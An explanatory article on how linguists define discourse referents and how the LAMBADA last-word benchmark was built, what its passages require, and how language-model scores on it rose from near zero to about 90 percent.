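# Do large language models keep track of discourse referents, and what does the LAMBADA last-word task show?

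## What is a discourse referent, and what counts as keeping track of one?

A discourse referent is a person or thing that a text has introduced and can refer back to. Linguists have used the term since the late 1960s. Readers keep track of discourse referents mostly without noticing. When they read "she" in a story, they know which of the women mentioned so far it means. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, now write long stories and answer questions about them, but researchers disagree over how well they tell apart the people and things in a text.

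In "Arthur owns a dog. It follows him everywhere," the first sentence introduces two referents, Arthur and his dog. The second introduces no new ones, since "it" refers to the dog and "him" to Arthur. A referring expression is a word or phrase that picks out a referent, such as a name ("Arthur"), a description ("the dog") or a pronoun ("him"). Coreference is the relation between two expressions that have the same referent, as "Arthur" and "him" do. Tracking referents means keeping Arthur and the dog distinct, along with the information given about each, so that later expressions can be matched to the right one. The example comes from *When a sentence does not introduce a discourse entity* (Schuster and Linzen, 2022), which uses "entity" where linguists use "referent".

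### When a phrase introduces a referent

The linguist Lauri Karttunen used the term in 1968, in *What Do Referential Indices Refer To?*, and developed the idea in *Discourse Referents*, a 1969 conference paper published as a book chapter in 1976. He imagined a machine that takes in a text and stores its content to answer questions later. The machine would need a file with a record for each individual in the text, containing all the information given about that individual. Karttunen wanted to know what such a machine would have to be able to do, though he did not think it practical at the time.

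One of its tasks would be to recognise when to open a new record. This is easy with an unfamiliar proper name but harder with an indefinite noun phrase such as "a car", which only sometimes introduces a referent. "It is black" can follow "Bill has a car" but not "Bill doesn't have a car", because the second sentence provides no car for "it" to refer to. The thing doesn't have to exist in the real world. A writer can describe a unicorn's gold mane after saying that Bill saw a unicorn, but not after saying that he didn't see one. Karttunen therefore defined an indefinite phrase as establishing a discourse referent if and only if a later pronoun or definite phrase, such as "the car", can corefer with it.

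Negation is only the simplest case. Karttunen went through many kinds of sentence, among them these:

| First sentence | Can the text go on to talk about "it"? |
|---|---|
| Bill has a car. | yes |
| Bill doesn't have a car. | no |
| John wants to catch a fish. | no |
| John managed to find an apartment. | yes |
| John failed to find an answer. | no |
| John didn't fail to find an answer. | yes |
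| Bill didn't realize that he had a dime. | yes |
| Does John have a car? | no |

Karttunen's rule, in outline, is that an indefinite phrase establishes a lasting referent when the speaker asserts, implies or presupposes the statement that contains it. "Managed to find" implies that John found an apartment, while "failed to find" implies that he found no answer, and "didn't fail to find" implies that he did find one. "Realize" presupposes that what follows it is true, so the dime is in Bill's pocket whether or not he realizes it. Listing the nouns in a text is therefore not enough to keep track of its referents. Schuster and Linzen later used several of these contrasts to test language models.

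Karttunen spent much of the paper on complications to this rule. "Bill didn't see a misprint" can mean that he saw none, or that there was a particular misprint that he missed. On the second reading, the writer can go on to say where the misprint was. Some referents are temporary. "You must write a letter to your parents" creates no actual letter, yet the speaker can add that it has to go by airmail, because "has to" is still about what must happen. The referent is no longer available for "They are expecting the letter," which is about what is actually happening. Other referents exist only in somebody's account. If Bill says he saw a lion in the street, a writer can report Bill's further claims about the lion without believing in it. Karttunen concluded that the machine must keep the speaker's world separate from the worlds of other people, and must sometimes delete a referent it has just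 set up.

### File cards and boxes

Zeevat, in *File Cards, Discourse Referents and the Objects of Belief*, compares the image of a file to historians' practice of keeping one card per topic, with cross-references to other cards. The linguist Irene Heim turned the image into a formal theory, file change semantics, in 1982 and 1983. Her rule is that an indefinite phrase must open a new card, and a definite phrase or pronoun must go on an existing one. According to *Heim (1982): File Change Semantics and Anaphora*, an online formalisation of the theory, a sentence that breaks this rule is neither true nor false.

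A three-sentence story from Heim shows how the file works. *Homework 4*, a course exercise on her 1983 paper, gives the cards after the second sentence, and the same rule produces the cards after the third.

| Sentence | Card 1 | Card 2 | Card 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman was bitten by a dog. | is a woman; 2 bit her | is a dog; bit 1 | |
| She hit it. | *add:* hit 2 | *add:* 1 hit it | |
| It jumped over a fence. | *no change* | *add:* jumped over 3 | is a fence; 2 jumped over it |

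The first sentence has two indefinite phrases, so the reader opens two cards, one for the woman and one for the dog, and writes the bite on both because it is a fact about each. The second sentence has only pronouns, so the reader only adds a line to each existing card. The third has one pronoun and one indefinite phrase, so the reader adds a line to the dog's card and opens a new card for the fence.

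Heim's rule excludes some mistakes. A reader cannot write "is a fence" on card 1, because "a fence" needs a new card, and cannot match "it" to a card 6 that doesn't exist yet. But the rule allows "it" to match either card 1 or card 2, because both are already in the file. To choose between them, the reader has to know that English speakers call a woman "she" and not "it", and in harder texts the choice can require a good deal of knowledge about the world.

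Hans Kamp arrived independently at a very similar theory in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discourse Representation Theory* (2007) sets it out. The hearer builds a structure with two parts, a list of referents and a list of conditions on them. "A farmer chased a donkey" gives:

`x, y | farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y)`

"He caught it" then brings in two more referents, v and w, with the condition `caught(v, w)` and a mark on each to show that it still needs an antecedent. The hearer most likely sets v = x and w = y, and the structure becomes:

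`x, y | farmer(x), donkey(y), chased(x, y), caught(x, y)`

The whole is true if there are individuals that x and y can stand for and that meet every condition on the list.

The gain over a flat file comes with negation. For "Pedro doesn't have a donkey" the hearer builds one structure inside another:

`x | Pedro(x), NOT ( y | donkey(y), owns(x, y) )`

The donkey, y, belongs to the inner structure. If the next sentence is "It is grey", its pronoun goes in the outer structure, where it cannot refer back to y. Karttunen's observation about negation therefore follows from how the structures get their meaning, without a special rule.

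Strictly speaking, "a donkey" in "Pedro owns a donkey" does not refer to anything. If it did, "Pedro does not own a donkey" would mean that there is some donkey he does not own, but it means that he owns none. In Kamp's theory, "a donkey" and a later "it" share a discourse referent, a place in the hearer's structure, even in a story about donkeys that never existed. Researchers who work on language models generally call this relation coreference too.

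### Four things that "tracking" can mean

In practice, "tracking" can mean at least four abilities. Kamp's hearer and Heim's reader exercise them all at once, but a reader may have some without the others. Suppose a story runs: "Maria phoned Tom from the station. She had missed her train, so he drove over to fetch her."

- Repeating a name already mentioned: where the text needs a name, the reader supplies "Maria" or "Tom" and not some name from outside the story.
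- Linking expressions to the same referent: the reader ties "she" and "her" to Maria, and "he" to Tom.
- Binding properties to the right referent: it is Maria who missed a train and Tom who has a car.
- Updating after a state change: once Tom has driven Maria home, she is no longer at the station.

A reader who can repeat names but cannot link expressions might be asked to complete the sentence "The one who had missed the train was ___." They will see that the answer should be a name from the story, and may well write "Tom" because his name came last. If they chose between the two names at random, they would write the right answer, "Maria", half the time. One right answer is therefore weak evidence of which ability produced it. This matters for LAMBADA, a 2016 test of guessing the last word of a story passage, because a right guess earns the same credit however the reader or model reached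 it.

Researchers also differ on which ability they mean. Schuster and Linzen tested whether a sentence has introduced a referent that later expressions can link to. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) emphasize updating, which means following where things are as a story unfolds, including facts the story doesn't state. For example, if someone takes the key out of a box that held only a key, a reader infers that the box is now empty. A model could do well on one of these tests and badly on the other without the results contradicting each other.

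The ideal file is also a stricter standard than most human reading meets. Drożdż and Heilbron cite psychological evidence that people often settle for a shallow, "good-enough" grasp of a text, and they argue that anyone judging a model against human readers has to test the human readers too.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce text, a program picks a token from that distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again. The same numbers give the probability of a whole continuation $w_1 \dots w_n$ after a context $c$, by multiplication:

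$$P(w_1 \dots w_n \mid c) = P(w_1 \mid c)\times P(w_2 \mid c, w_1)\times \dots \times P(w_n \mid c, w_1 \dots w_{n-1})$$

This lets a researcher test a model without asking it questions. The researcher gives the model a story in which somebody moves a key from a drawer to a bag, then compares the probability the model assigns to "The key is in the bag" with the probability it assigns to "The key is in the drawer".

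The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. If a character appears only in text that has dropped out of the window, the model has nothing to link a later "she" to. The model has no file even for text inside the window. Schuster and Linzen note that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two earlier OpenAI models, have no explicit representation of referents. Whatever such a model has in place of cards must be in its internal activity, the long lists of numbers that it computes for each token to make a prediction.

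A base model has learned only to predict text. Most chatbots run on instruction-trained models, which start as base models and are then trained further to follow requests. The difference affects what a test measures. Drożdż and Heilbron gave short stories about moving objects to both versions of OLMo 2, an openly published family of models, and tested them by direct question and by comparing probabilities. Instruction training raised accuracy on the direct questions by up to 52.4 percentage points. It did not generally improve results on the probability comparison, where the smallest model fell from 88.5 to 78.0 percent. A base model that gives a bad answer to "Where is the key?" may therefore have kept track of the key but be poor at answering questions.

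### Outputs, probes and interventions

Most of the evidence about referent tracking comes from a model's outputs, either the words it produces or the probabilities it assigns. Outputs can show that a model gets a certain kind of item right, which is what people want to know for many practical purposes, but they can't by themselves show how it does so. When a model gives "it has a red collar" a low probability after "John doesn't own a dog", it may have represented that the negation keeps "a dog" from introducing a referent, as in Karttunen's account. Schuster and Linzen suggest that the model may instead have learned that negated clauses often come before an "it" that refers to nothing, as in "it's not a big deal". Careful test design can rule out such shortcuts one at a time. Even near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a coherent internal representation, as Vafa and colleagues (2024)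 found when they trained models on routes through a city and the models' internal maps made no spatial sense.

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some fact, such as whether a box is empty, directly from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activity carries information about the fact, but the model may not use that information when it predicts the next word. The probe's success may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Li and colleagues (2021) used probes to read the states of things in a text from model activity, but according to Drożdż and Heilbron, Kim and Schuster (2023) later showed that most of the reported accuracy came from trivial cases.

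Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the model's internal activity and seeing how its answer changes. Suppose a text says that the apple is in Box 1 and the peach is in Box 2. The researcher finds the activity that seems to hold the apple's location and overwrites it with activity from another text in which the apple is in Box 2. If the model now places the apple in Box 2 and leaves the peach where it was, that activity helped to cause the answer. This is stronger evidence than a probe can give, but it covers only the texts and the parts of the model that the researcher altered. Overwriting may also put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. If the answer doesn't change, some other part of the model may hold the same information.

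The task limits what interventions can show, just as it does for outputs. Prakash and colleagues (2024) identified circuits, sets of model components that work together, for tracking referents in base models, but their simplified task involved no changes of state. Their result is therefore evidence about binding, but it doesn't show whether the models update their record of a referent when its state changes.

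## How was LAMBADA built, and what do its passages ask of a reader?

LAMBADA is a set of 10,022 short passages from novels, each missing its last word. People can guess the word after reading the whole passage, but not after reading only the last sentence. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016) introduced it in *The LAMBADA dataset* to test whether language models use context beyond the sentence. Pezzelle (2025), one of its makers, looked back on it in *The LAMBADA Dataset* and described it as an essential benchmark for language models.

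In 2016, LAMBADA's makers worried that neural networks seemed to understand more than they did because they picked up so many statistical regularities from large text collections. Their example was a conversational system that Vinyals and Le had built the year before. When a person asked what its job was, the system said it was a lawyer. When the person then asked what it did, it said it was a doctor. Each answer suits its question, but the two are inconsistent. A system with a file card for itself, in Karttunen and Heim's sense, would have had "lawyer" on the card before the second question.

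Paperno and colleagues chose word prediction largely for practical reasons. Any speaker of English can attempt it, so they could check the difficulty of each item with ordinary readers. A language model can also attempt it without any training beyond raw text. They also thought word prediction could test almost any aspect of understanding, from coreference to the meanings of ambiguous words.

### Two earlier tests

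In a cloze task, a reader supplies a word removed from a text. Two large cloze datasets for language models existed before LAMBADA, one made from news articles and one from children's books.

For *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues collected about 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Both outlets summarize each article in a few bullet points, which the researchers turned into questions by replacing one name at a time with a blank. One article was about the BBC dropping the television presenter Jeremy Clarkson for attacking a producer. In the question, the blank replaced the name of the producer who would not press charges, Oisin Tymon, which appears in the article.

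A reader who had followed the news could have answered that question without the article. Some questions could even be answered from their wording alone, since "Can fish oils help fight prostate X?" has only one likely answer. Hermann and colleagues therefore ran a coreference program over each article and replaced every name with an arbitrary code, using the same code for all mentions the program had linked. "Jeremy Clarkson" and "Clarkson" both became ent212, and Tymon became ent193. The codes changed each time a model processed the item, so it could not learn anything about ent212 from other articles.

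This made the article necessary, but it also meant that the program had done part of the referent tracking before the model started. Most questions also didn't need much of the article. Chen, Bolton and Manning (2016), in *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task*, checked 100 of the CNN questions by hand and found only 2 that required a reader to combine several sentences. For 54, a single sentence in the article gave the answer in the same words or a paraphrase, and for another 19 a partial clue such as a shared word was enough. Probably no one could answer the other 25 with confidence, because the coreference program had made a serious mistake in 8 and the remaining 17 were too ambiguous or too hard.

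Paperno and colleagues noted other ways the news task differed from the test they wanted. Its missing word was always a name, and its bullet points summed up an article. They wanted a sentence that carried a story forward, so that a reader would have to judge what could plausibly come next.

The Children's Book Test came closer to this. In *The Goldilocks Principle*, Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015) took 21-sentence passages from children's books, removed a word from the last sentence and offered ten words from the passage as possible answers. In one item, Mr. Baxter warns a new teacher, Esther, that Mr. Cropper is sly and set against female teachers. Esther later meets Cropper and is relieved to find him charming. The last sentence is "She thought that Mr. ___ had exaggerated matters a little." The answer is Baxter, which a reader can find only by keeping track of which man gave the warning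 and which it was about.

Not every item was like this one, which added to the need for LAMBADA. Hill and colleagues also asked 15 native speakers to answer a sample of the questions, showing some of them only the last sentence and others all 21 sentences.

| Missing word | Correct with the last sentence only | Correct with all 21 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 52.0% | 81.6% |
| Common noun | 64.4% | 81.6% |
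| Verb | 71.6% | 82.8% |
| Preposition | 67.6% | 70.8% |

People got more than half of the names right without the story and still missed almost a fifth with it. The story hardly helped with prepositions. A model could therefore score well on this test while ignoring most of the text. Paperno and colleagues concluded that only a small portion of the test's items required wider context, and they set out to build a dataset containing only such items.

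### From 5,325 novels to candidate passages

LAMBADA's passages come from the Book Corpus, a collection of novels that other researchers had gathered from the web. Removing duplicates and potentially offensive texts left 5,325 novels with 465 million words. LAMBADA's creators wanted unpublished novels because general knowledge would be of little use with them. Many people know who Mr. Darcy marries without reading the passage, but they are unlikely to know such things about characters in an obscure book.

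They then split the novels at random into two halves. One half, with 2,662 novels and 203 million words, is for training models, and all the test passages come from the other. This prevents a model from learning from chapter 2 of a novel who the heroine's brother is and using that to complete a test passage from chapter 9.

The protection is weaker than it looks. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, traced the books to Smashwords, a website where authors publish their own e-books, so "unpublished" was not quite accurate. The collection contains a lot of romance (26 percent of the books) and fantasy (14 percent), and it has no record of which books belong to the same series or share characters. A random division can therefore put the first book of a series in the training half and its sequel in the test half. The division also gives no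 protection when developers train a model on the whole Book Corpus. Bandy and Vincent list OpenAI's GPT models and Google's BERT among the systems trained on it, and such models may well have processed the test passages during training.

Each passage consists of a context followed by a target sentence, whose last word is the target word that the reader has to guess. Paperno and colleagues built the context by adding whole sentences, working backwards from the target sentence, until it had at least 50 tokens. The context averages 4.6 sentences, and the whole passage averages 75 tokens. They put the missing word at the end because they thought people would find that more natural, though their purposes did not require it.

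Whatever the reader needs is therefore only a few sentences away, so a LAMBADA passage can't test whether a model remembers a character from an earlier chapter. The passages also begin in the middle of a scene. One opens with "He shook his head" and never gives the man's name. The reader has no card for "he" yet, so despite Heim's rule for pronouns they have to start one and fill it in as they read.

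Before paying anyone to read passages, the researchers filtered them with four simple language models. They discarded a passage if any of the four assigned its target word a probability of 0.00175 or more, which is about 1 in 570. One model was a ready-made neural network. The researchers trained the other three on the Book Corpus: two more neural networks and a 4-gram model, which predicts each word from the three words before it. They argued that if such simple models gave a word a reasonable probability, a person could probably guess it from the words just before it.

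This filter removes passages that were easy for simple models in 2016. It can't show that the remaining passages depend on their context, because a word can also get a low probability by being rare or a strange choice. It also biases the dataset against the kind of model it uses. Paperno and colleagues admitted that standard language models were "bound to fail" on LAMBADA by design, so the near-zero scores of the first models they tested partly result from how they picked the passages.

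### Three rounds of guessing

The researchers hired people through CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing service, to do the rest of the selection. More than 200,000 passages entered the first round.

| Round | What the reader saw | The passage stayed in if | Share of all passages lost | Left out of every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | context and target sentence | one person guessed the word | 84–86% | about 15 |
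| 2 | context and target sentence | another person guessed it too | 6–7% | 8 or 9 |
| 3 | target sentence only | ten people failed, with three guesses each | 3–5% | about 4 |

Only about 1 passage in 25 was kept, at an average cost of $1.24 per kept passage. No participant saw the same passage both with and without its context. A guess counted as correct only if it exactly matched the novelist's word, so even a good synonym was marked wrong. The researchers considered accepting other plausible words, but they couldn't afford the several extra people per passage needed to judge which words were plausible.

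The LAMBADA team added the second reader after a pilot study. With only one reader, the passages that passed ranged from obvious to fairly difficult, and some passed because the reader was unusually good or lucky. The losses in the table support this, since the second reader failed on roughly 4 in 10 of the words that the first had guessed. Two readers don't remove luck altogether, and Chu, Wang and colleagues (2017) found in *Broad Context Language Modeling as Reading Comprehension* that a third reader does not always agree with the first two.

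A rough calculation gives an idea of what can slip through. Let $p$ be the share of readers who would guess the word from the whole passage, and $q$ the share who would guess it from the target sentence alone, given three tries. If the readers guess independently, the passage survives all three rounds with probability

$$p^2(1-q)^{10}$$

If half of all readers would guess the word from the passage and none would guess it from the sentence alone, the probability that the word gets into the dataset is $0.5^2 = 0.25$. If every reader would guess it from the passage but one in ten would also guess it from the sentence alone, the probability is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. With three in ten, it drops below 0.03. The rounds are therefore better at removing passages that plainly don't need their context than at removing borderline ones.

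Across the whole dataset, the guessing rounds are strong evidence that people need something from outside the target sentence, but they don't show what. Readers saw either the full context or none of it, never a context with its sentences shuffled or a bare list of its names. A passage that contains only one name, with a gap that obviously calls for a name, passes as easily as one that takes careful reading. Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI benchmarks, describes LAMBADA as a test that stresses "entity tracking", among other things. Many of the passages do require some entity tracking, but no step in the construction checked whether a correct guess depended on tracking a referent.

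The surviving passages form a development set of 4,869, for tuning models, and a test set of 5,153 from different novels. Paperno and colleagues also made a control set of 5,000 unfiltered passages of the same form from the test novels. If a model does much better on the control set than on LAMBADA, as their own models did, its failure on LAMBADA is not due to a general inability to predict words in novels. The dataset's readme file, a copy of which is on DagsHub, gives a list of 112,745 words from which the answer must come. Random guessing is therefore almost never right, whereas it scores 10 percent on the Children's Book Test.

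### What the filters let through

To see what the guessing rounds had selected, the researchers compared LAMBADA with a random sample of 5,000 passages from the pool that entered the first round. The biggest difference is that the target word, or another form of it, occurs in the context of over 80 percent of LAMBADA passages but fewer than 15 percent of those in the pool. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) later reported similar figures, more than 83 percent for the development set and 14 percent for the control set, and Chu and colleagues report almost the same numbers.

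Names are a large part of the reason. Proper nouns make up 48 percent of the target words, common nouns 37 percent and verbs 7.7 percent. Paperno and colleagues checked the proper nouns by hand and found every one of them in its context, as one would expect, since readers can't guess a character's name if the story hasn't mentioned it. Proper nouns are much more common in LAMBADA than in the pool. The pool had already gone through the language-model filter, so the human readers' guesses must have raised their share.

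The way LAMBADA was built favoured names as answers. Two readers had to produce exactly the same word as the novelist, and a name has no synonyms. The gap takes only a single word, so after "said" a reader can't write "the old man" and is left with a name or possibly a pronoun. People who saw only the target sentence were unlikely to guess the right name out of thousands.

Other kinds of words tended to fail in one round or another. Readers could often guess common verbs such as "ask" and "answer", or adverbs such as "now" and "quickly", from the target sentence alone, so those passages dropped out. Adverbs such as "innocently" and "confidently" are hard to guess even with the whole passage. Pronouns make up only 0.3 percent of the targets, probably because English has so few of them that three guesses will usually cover the plausible ones. A reader may still have to work out what several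 pronouns in the passage refer to in order to guess the target word.

Since verbs are rare among the targets and repeated mentions of the same referent are common, the researchers tentatively suggested that readers find it easier to keep track of who and what a story is about than to follow its sequence of events. They said that this needed more research, and there is good reason to doubt it because the task requires an exact match. A reader may follow the events perfectly and write "left" where the novelist wrote "went", which hardly ever happens with names.

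Direct speech is also more common in LAMBADA than in the pool, appearing in 71 percent of passages compared with 61 percent. Paperno and colleagues left the reason open. One possible reason is that lines of dialogue often end in "said" and a name.

In about 16 percent of the passages, the target word does not occur in the context. Most of these targets are strongly implied by something else in the passage. Among the verbs and adjectives in this group, about a third have a closely related word in the context, such as "death" for the target "died". Other cases take more inference. In one passage, the characters have been on an icy road for an hour, and the last sentence says that Jack was happy to do all of the driving, where "driving" is the target.

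### Gabriel, the camera and the coffee

Paperno and colleagues printed ten passages as examples. Three of them, with the answers "Gabriel", "camera" and "coffee", call for quite different abilities.

The "Gabriel" passage is a conversation about an unnamed man. A woman tells Gabriel she would have expected him to find the man rather dry, and Gabriel says he doesn't know about that. Heather calls the man a great craftsman, and Flannery agrees. The target sentence is "And Polish, to boot," said ___.

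To fill the gap, the reader has to decide who is speaking. The passage contains three names, so a reader who picks one at random will be right one time in three. Picking the most recent name gives "Flannery", but Flannery has just spoken and would hardly need a new "said". Heather is harder to rule out, because she could be adding to her own praise of the man. Gabriel is still the better guess, since the conversation began with his opinion and he has been silent for two lines. A reader can reach that guess by following whose turn it is, with very little idea of what the speakers are talking about. The passage gives more information about the craftsman than about anyone else, but the reader doesn't need to know anything about him.

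In the "camera" passage, a man steps back, shakes his head and holds up his hands, with a cigarette in his mouth. Julia reassures him that he can do it. She says she has already focused on her friend and tells him, "You just have to click the shutter, on top, here." The man nods, throws away his cigarette and takes the ___.

The word "the" suggests something already in the scene, but no earlier phrase has introduced a camera, so the reader has to infer one from "focused" and "shutter". Linguists call it bridging when a reader adds an object to the scene because another object or event implies it. Even then, "took the picture" would make good sense. "Camera" fits better because the man has been holding his hands up to refuse something, and Julia is showing him where the shutter is. She must still have the camera, and he can't take a picture until he takes it from her. Keeping track of who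 is holding what therefore gives a reader a reason to prefer "camera", though a reader who hasn't done so may write it anyway because it goes so well with "shutter".

In the passage whose missing word is "coffee", the narrator leaves a stifling kitchen to eat breakfast under a tree. Breakfast is buttery toasted bread and fresh fruit, and even the water is tasty because it is so clean and cold. The passage ends with "It almost made up for the lack of ___."

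The passage never mentions coffee, so there is no earlier referent to find. The reader has to know what people like to drink at breakfast and notice that "even the water" suggests the missing word is a drink, not a food. The target word doesn't introduce a referent either, for the same reason that "a car" doesn't in Karttunen's "Bill doesn't have a car". A model that can't keep referents apart could still fill this gap if its training text included enough descriptions of breakfast.

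## How did LAMBADA scores rise from zero to about 90 percent?

In 2016, no language model got more than 0.1 percent of LAMBADA's missing words right. By 2022, the best score was 89.7 percent. Most of the rise came from models that were better at predicting stories. But several large jumps came from changes to the procedure that didn't make the models any better at following a story, such as limiting the answers to words in the passage or making it clear that the sentence needed exactly one more word.

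| Year | What produced the answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Five language models | 0–0.1% |
| 2016 | A random capitalized word from the passage | 7.3% |
| 2017 | The most frequent content word in the context | 11.7% |
| 2017 | A neural network that picks a word from the context | 49.0% |
| 2018 | A similar network with extra help on names | 59.2% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | 52.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2, with very common words ruled out | 63.2% |
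| 2020 | GPT-3 | 76.2% |
| 2020 | GPT-3, with a blank to fill and 15 solved examples | 86.4% |
| 2022 | Google's PaLM, with solved examples | 89.7% |

### Picking a word from the passage

Paperno and colleagues tested two models that count word sequences and three neural networks. All five did worse than a program that picked a capitalized word from the passage at random. This was partly because of the filtering. On the unfiltered control passages, the same models got between 8.5 and 21.9 percent right.

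Near misses also don't count toward accuracy. One of the word-counting models had a cache, which raises the probability of words that have recently appeared. It ranked the right word among its top 87 out of 60,000 on half of the LAMBADA passages, but its accuracy was only 0.1 percent.

Because the answer is usually somewhere in the context, Chu and colleagues allowed only words from the context as answers, leaving out very common words such as "the". Choosing randomly among the remaining words was right 5.6 percent of the time, and choosing the most frequent one was right 11.7 percent of the time. With the same restriction, a word-counting model scored 10.7 percent and a neural language model 9.2 percent, while comparable models without it had scored about zero. The first ten points or so of the rise therefore required almost no understanding of the passage.

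The next jump came from neural readers, networks designed to find an answer in a text. Chu and colleagues trained several of them on 1.6 million passages from the Book Corpus, all chosen so that the last word also appeared earlier. The more successful readers give each position $i$ in the context a weight $\alpha_i$, depending on how well it seems to fit the gap. The weights add up to 1, and the score of a candidate word $a$ is the sum of the weights at every position where it occurs:

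$$P(a) = \sum_{i \,:\, x_i = a} \alpha_i$$

If "Anna" occurs twice with a weight of 0.2 each time and "Peter" occurs once with a weight of 0.3, the reader picks "Anna", because its weights add up to 0.4. The best reader also received simple facts about each word, such as how often it occurred and whether the word before it matched the word before the gap. It scored 49.0 percent, out of a possible maximum of about 83 percent, because the other answers are not in the context.

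This reader was good at LAMBADA but poor at predicting words in general. It scored 9.3 percent on the unfiltered passages, less than half the score of the best 2016 language model, largely because the last word of an ordinary passage rarely appears earlier in the passage.

Hoang, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *Entity Tracking Improves Cloze-style Reading Comprehension*, tried to improve such a reader by helping it keep track of people. In one of their passages, Julie is driving and talking to a friend called Marsh about a teenager, Amy. The last line begins "don't apologize for me," followed by a gap for the name of the person addressed. The answer is "Julie", and knowing who is speaking helps because it rules out the speaker's own name. The researchers labelled the words that named people and used simple rules to guess who was speaking each quotation. They also trained the reader on an extra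 task, predicting each repeated name from the text before it.

With both kinds of help, the reader scored 59.2 percent. Referent tracking explains only part of the ten-point rise since 2017, because Hoang and colleagues' basic reader already scored 55.6 percent without this help. The labels and speaker guesses raised the score to 59.1 percent, and the extra exercise then added only 0.2 points. On its own, the exercise added 1.3 points to the basic reader, so it probably taught the reader much of what the labels already supplied. Help with people thus added about 3.6 points, and part of that gain came from a set of hand-written rules.

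### Predicting a last word instead of a next word

OpenAI returned to ordinary language modelling with GPT-2, which it trained on web pages to predict the next token. The model had no special training for LAMBADA and no list of permitted answers. Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that it got 52.66 percent of the words right, compared with 19 percent for the best earlier language model.

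Radford and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's wrong predictions were reasonable ways to continue the sentence but not to end it. After "It almost made up for the lack of", for example, a writer might well continue with "a", as in "a good cup of coffee". Nothing in the passage indicates that the next word has to be the last. They therefore ruled out a list of very common words that seldom end a sentence. Accuracy rose by more than ten points, to 63.24 percent, with no change to the model.

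GPT-2 was tested without Chu and colleagues' restriction to words in the context. The GPT-2 paper reports that 19 percent of the answers do not appear there, and GPT-2 predicted enough of those correctly that the restriction would have lowered its score.

GPT-3 makes it possible to measure the two kinds of gain separately. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight versions of it on the same amount of text. They differ in their number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. The researchers first had each version simply continue the passage. They then marked the gap with a blank and put 15 solved examples before it, in this style: "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ___," with the answer "Bob". Seven of the eight sizes give these results:

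| Parameters | Continue the passage | Fill the blank, after 15 examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 42.7% | 22.0% | −20.7 |
| 350 million | 54.3% | 40.4% | −13.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 63.6% | 57.0% | −6.6 |
| 2.7 billion | 67.1% | 78.1% | +11.0 |
| 6.7 billion | 70.3% | 79.1% | +8.8 |
| 13 billion | 72.5% | 81.3% | +8.8 |
| 175 billion | 76.2% | 86.4% | +10.2 |

The scores for continuing the passage are the clearest evidence that better prediction raises LAMBADA scores, because only the size of the model changes. The rise from 42.7 to 76.2 percent was also evidence against a recent argument about larger models. Some researchers had concluded that further scaling was not the best way to make progress, after a model twice the size of an earlier one gained only 1.5 points on LAMBADA.

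The blank showed that one word was missing, but only the larger models could use this hint. The smallest model's score fell by half, presumably because the unfamiliar format hurt more than the hint helped. One example was not enough even for the largest model, which scored 72.5 percent, less than with no examples.

Brown and colleagues also list a score of 77.8 percent for a version without blanks. If that version included the solved examples, as seems likely, the examples alone added less than two points and the blank added almost nine. The probabilities fit this explanation. The average probability (a geometric mean) that GPT-3 gave to the right word was about a third when it continued the passage and just over a half when it filled the blank. The blank probably shifted probability away from words that could continue the sentence but not finish it.

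Human readers had always known that they were supplying one last word, so the blank was not cheating. It removed a disadvantage that only the models had, but the resulting gain is not evidence of better referent tracking. The 23.5-point rise in accuracy on plain continuation from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might reflect a better grasp of stories, while the ten points from GPT-2's word filter and the ten from GPT-3's blank mostly reflect a better description of the task. PaLM's 89.7 percent in 2022 also relied on solved examples, so it should be compared with GPT-3's 86.4 percent, not its 76.2.

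### How well do people do?

Chu and colleagues had one native English speaker guess the last word of 100 randomly chosen LAMBADA passages. The speaker got 86 right: 79 of the 87 where the word appeared earlier in the passage, and 7 of the 13 where it did not.

This is below 100 percent, even though two people had already guessed every word in the dataset, because some of those guesses were lucky. Suppose that half of the candidate passages are clear enough that everyone guesses the word, and that each reader has an even chance on the other half. Two readers will both guess the word in all of the clear passages and in a quarter of the uncertain ones. The uncertain passages then make up a fifth of the dataset, and a third reader can expect to get 90 percent right.

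The 86 percent is not an upper limit either. With only 100 passages, the margin of error runs from roughly 78 to 91 percent, and another reader might score higher or lower. Some of the 14 misses may also have been good words that the novelist didn't use. A model trained on a great deal of fiction could learn to predict a novelist's choice more often than most readers can, without understanding the scene better than they do. The scores of GPT-3 and PaLM are therefore close to human performance, but the evidence is too limited to show whether they are above or below it.

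The same annotator correctly guessed the last word of only 36 of 100 unfiltered passages. The best 2016 language model was therefore about 14 points behind a person on ordinary passages, but 86 points behind on LAMBADA. The filtering made the models of the time look especially bad, and some of the later rise came from testing newer models on passages that had been filtered using older ones.

### Why published scores often don't match

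Two versions of LAMBADA are in common use. The official one is in lower case and splits words and punctuation in an old-fashioned way, so "don't" becomes "do n't". OpenAI used a version that keeps capital letters and normal punctuation, which is closer to the text language models learn from. Capital letters also make names easier to recognise, and almost half of the answers are names.

In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) found out how much this can matter when they tested T0, a model trained to follow written instructions for many tasks.

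| Version of LAMBADA | Format | T0's score |
|---|---|---|
| Official | continue the passage | 18.7% |
| Official | fill the blank | 27.8% |
| OpenAI's | fill the blank | 40.5% |

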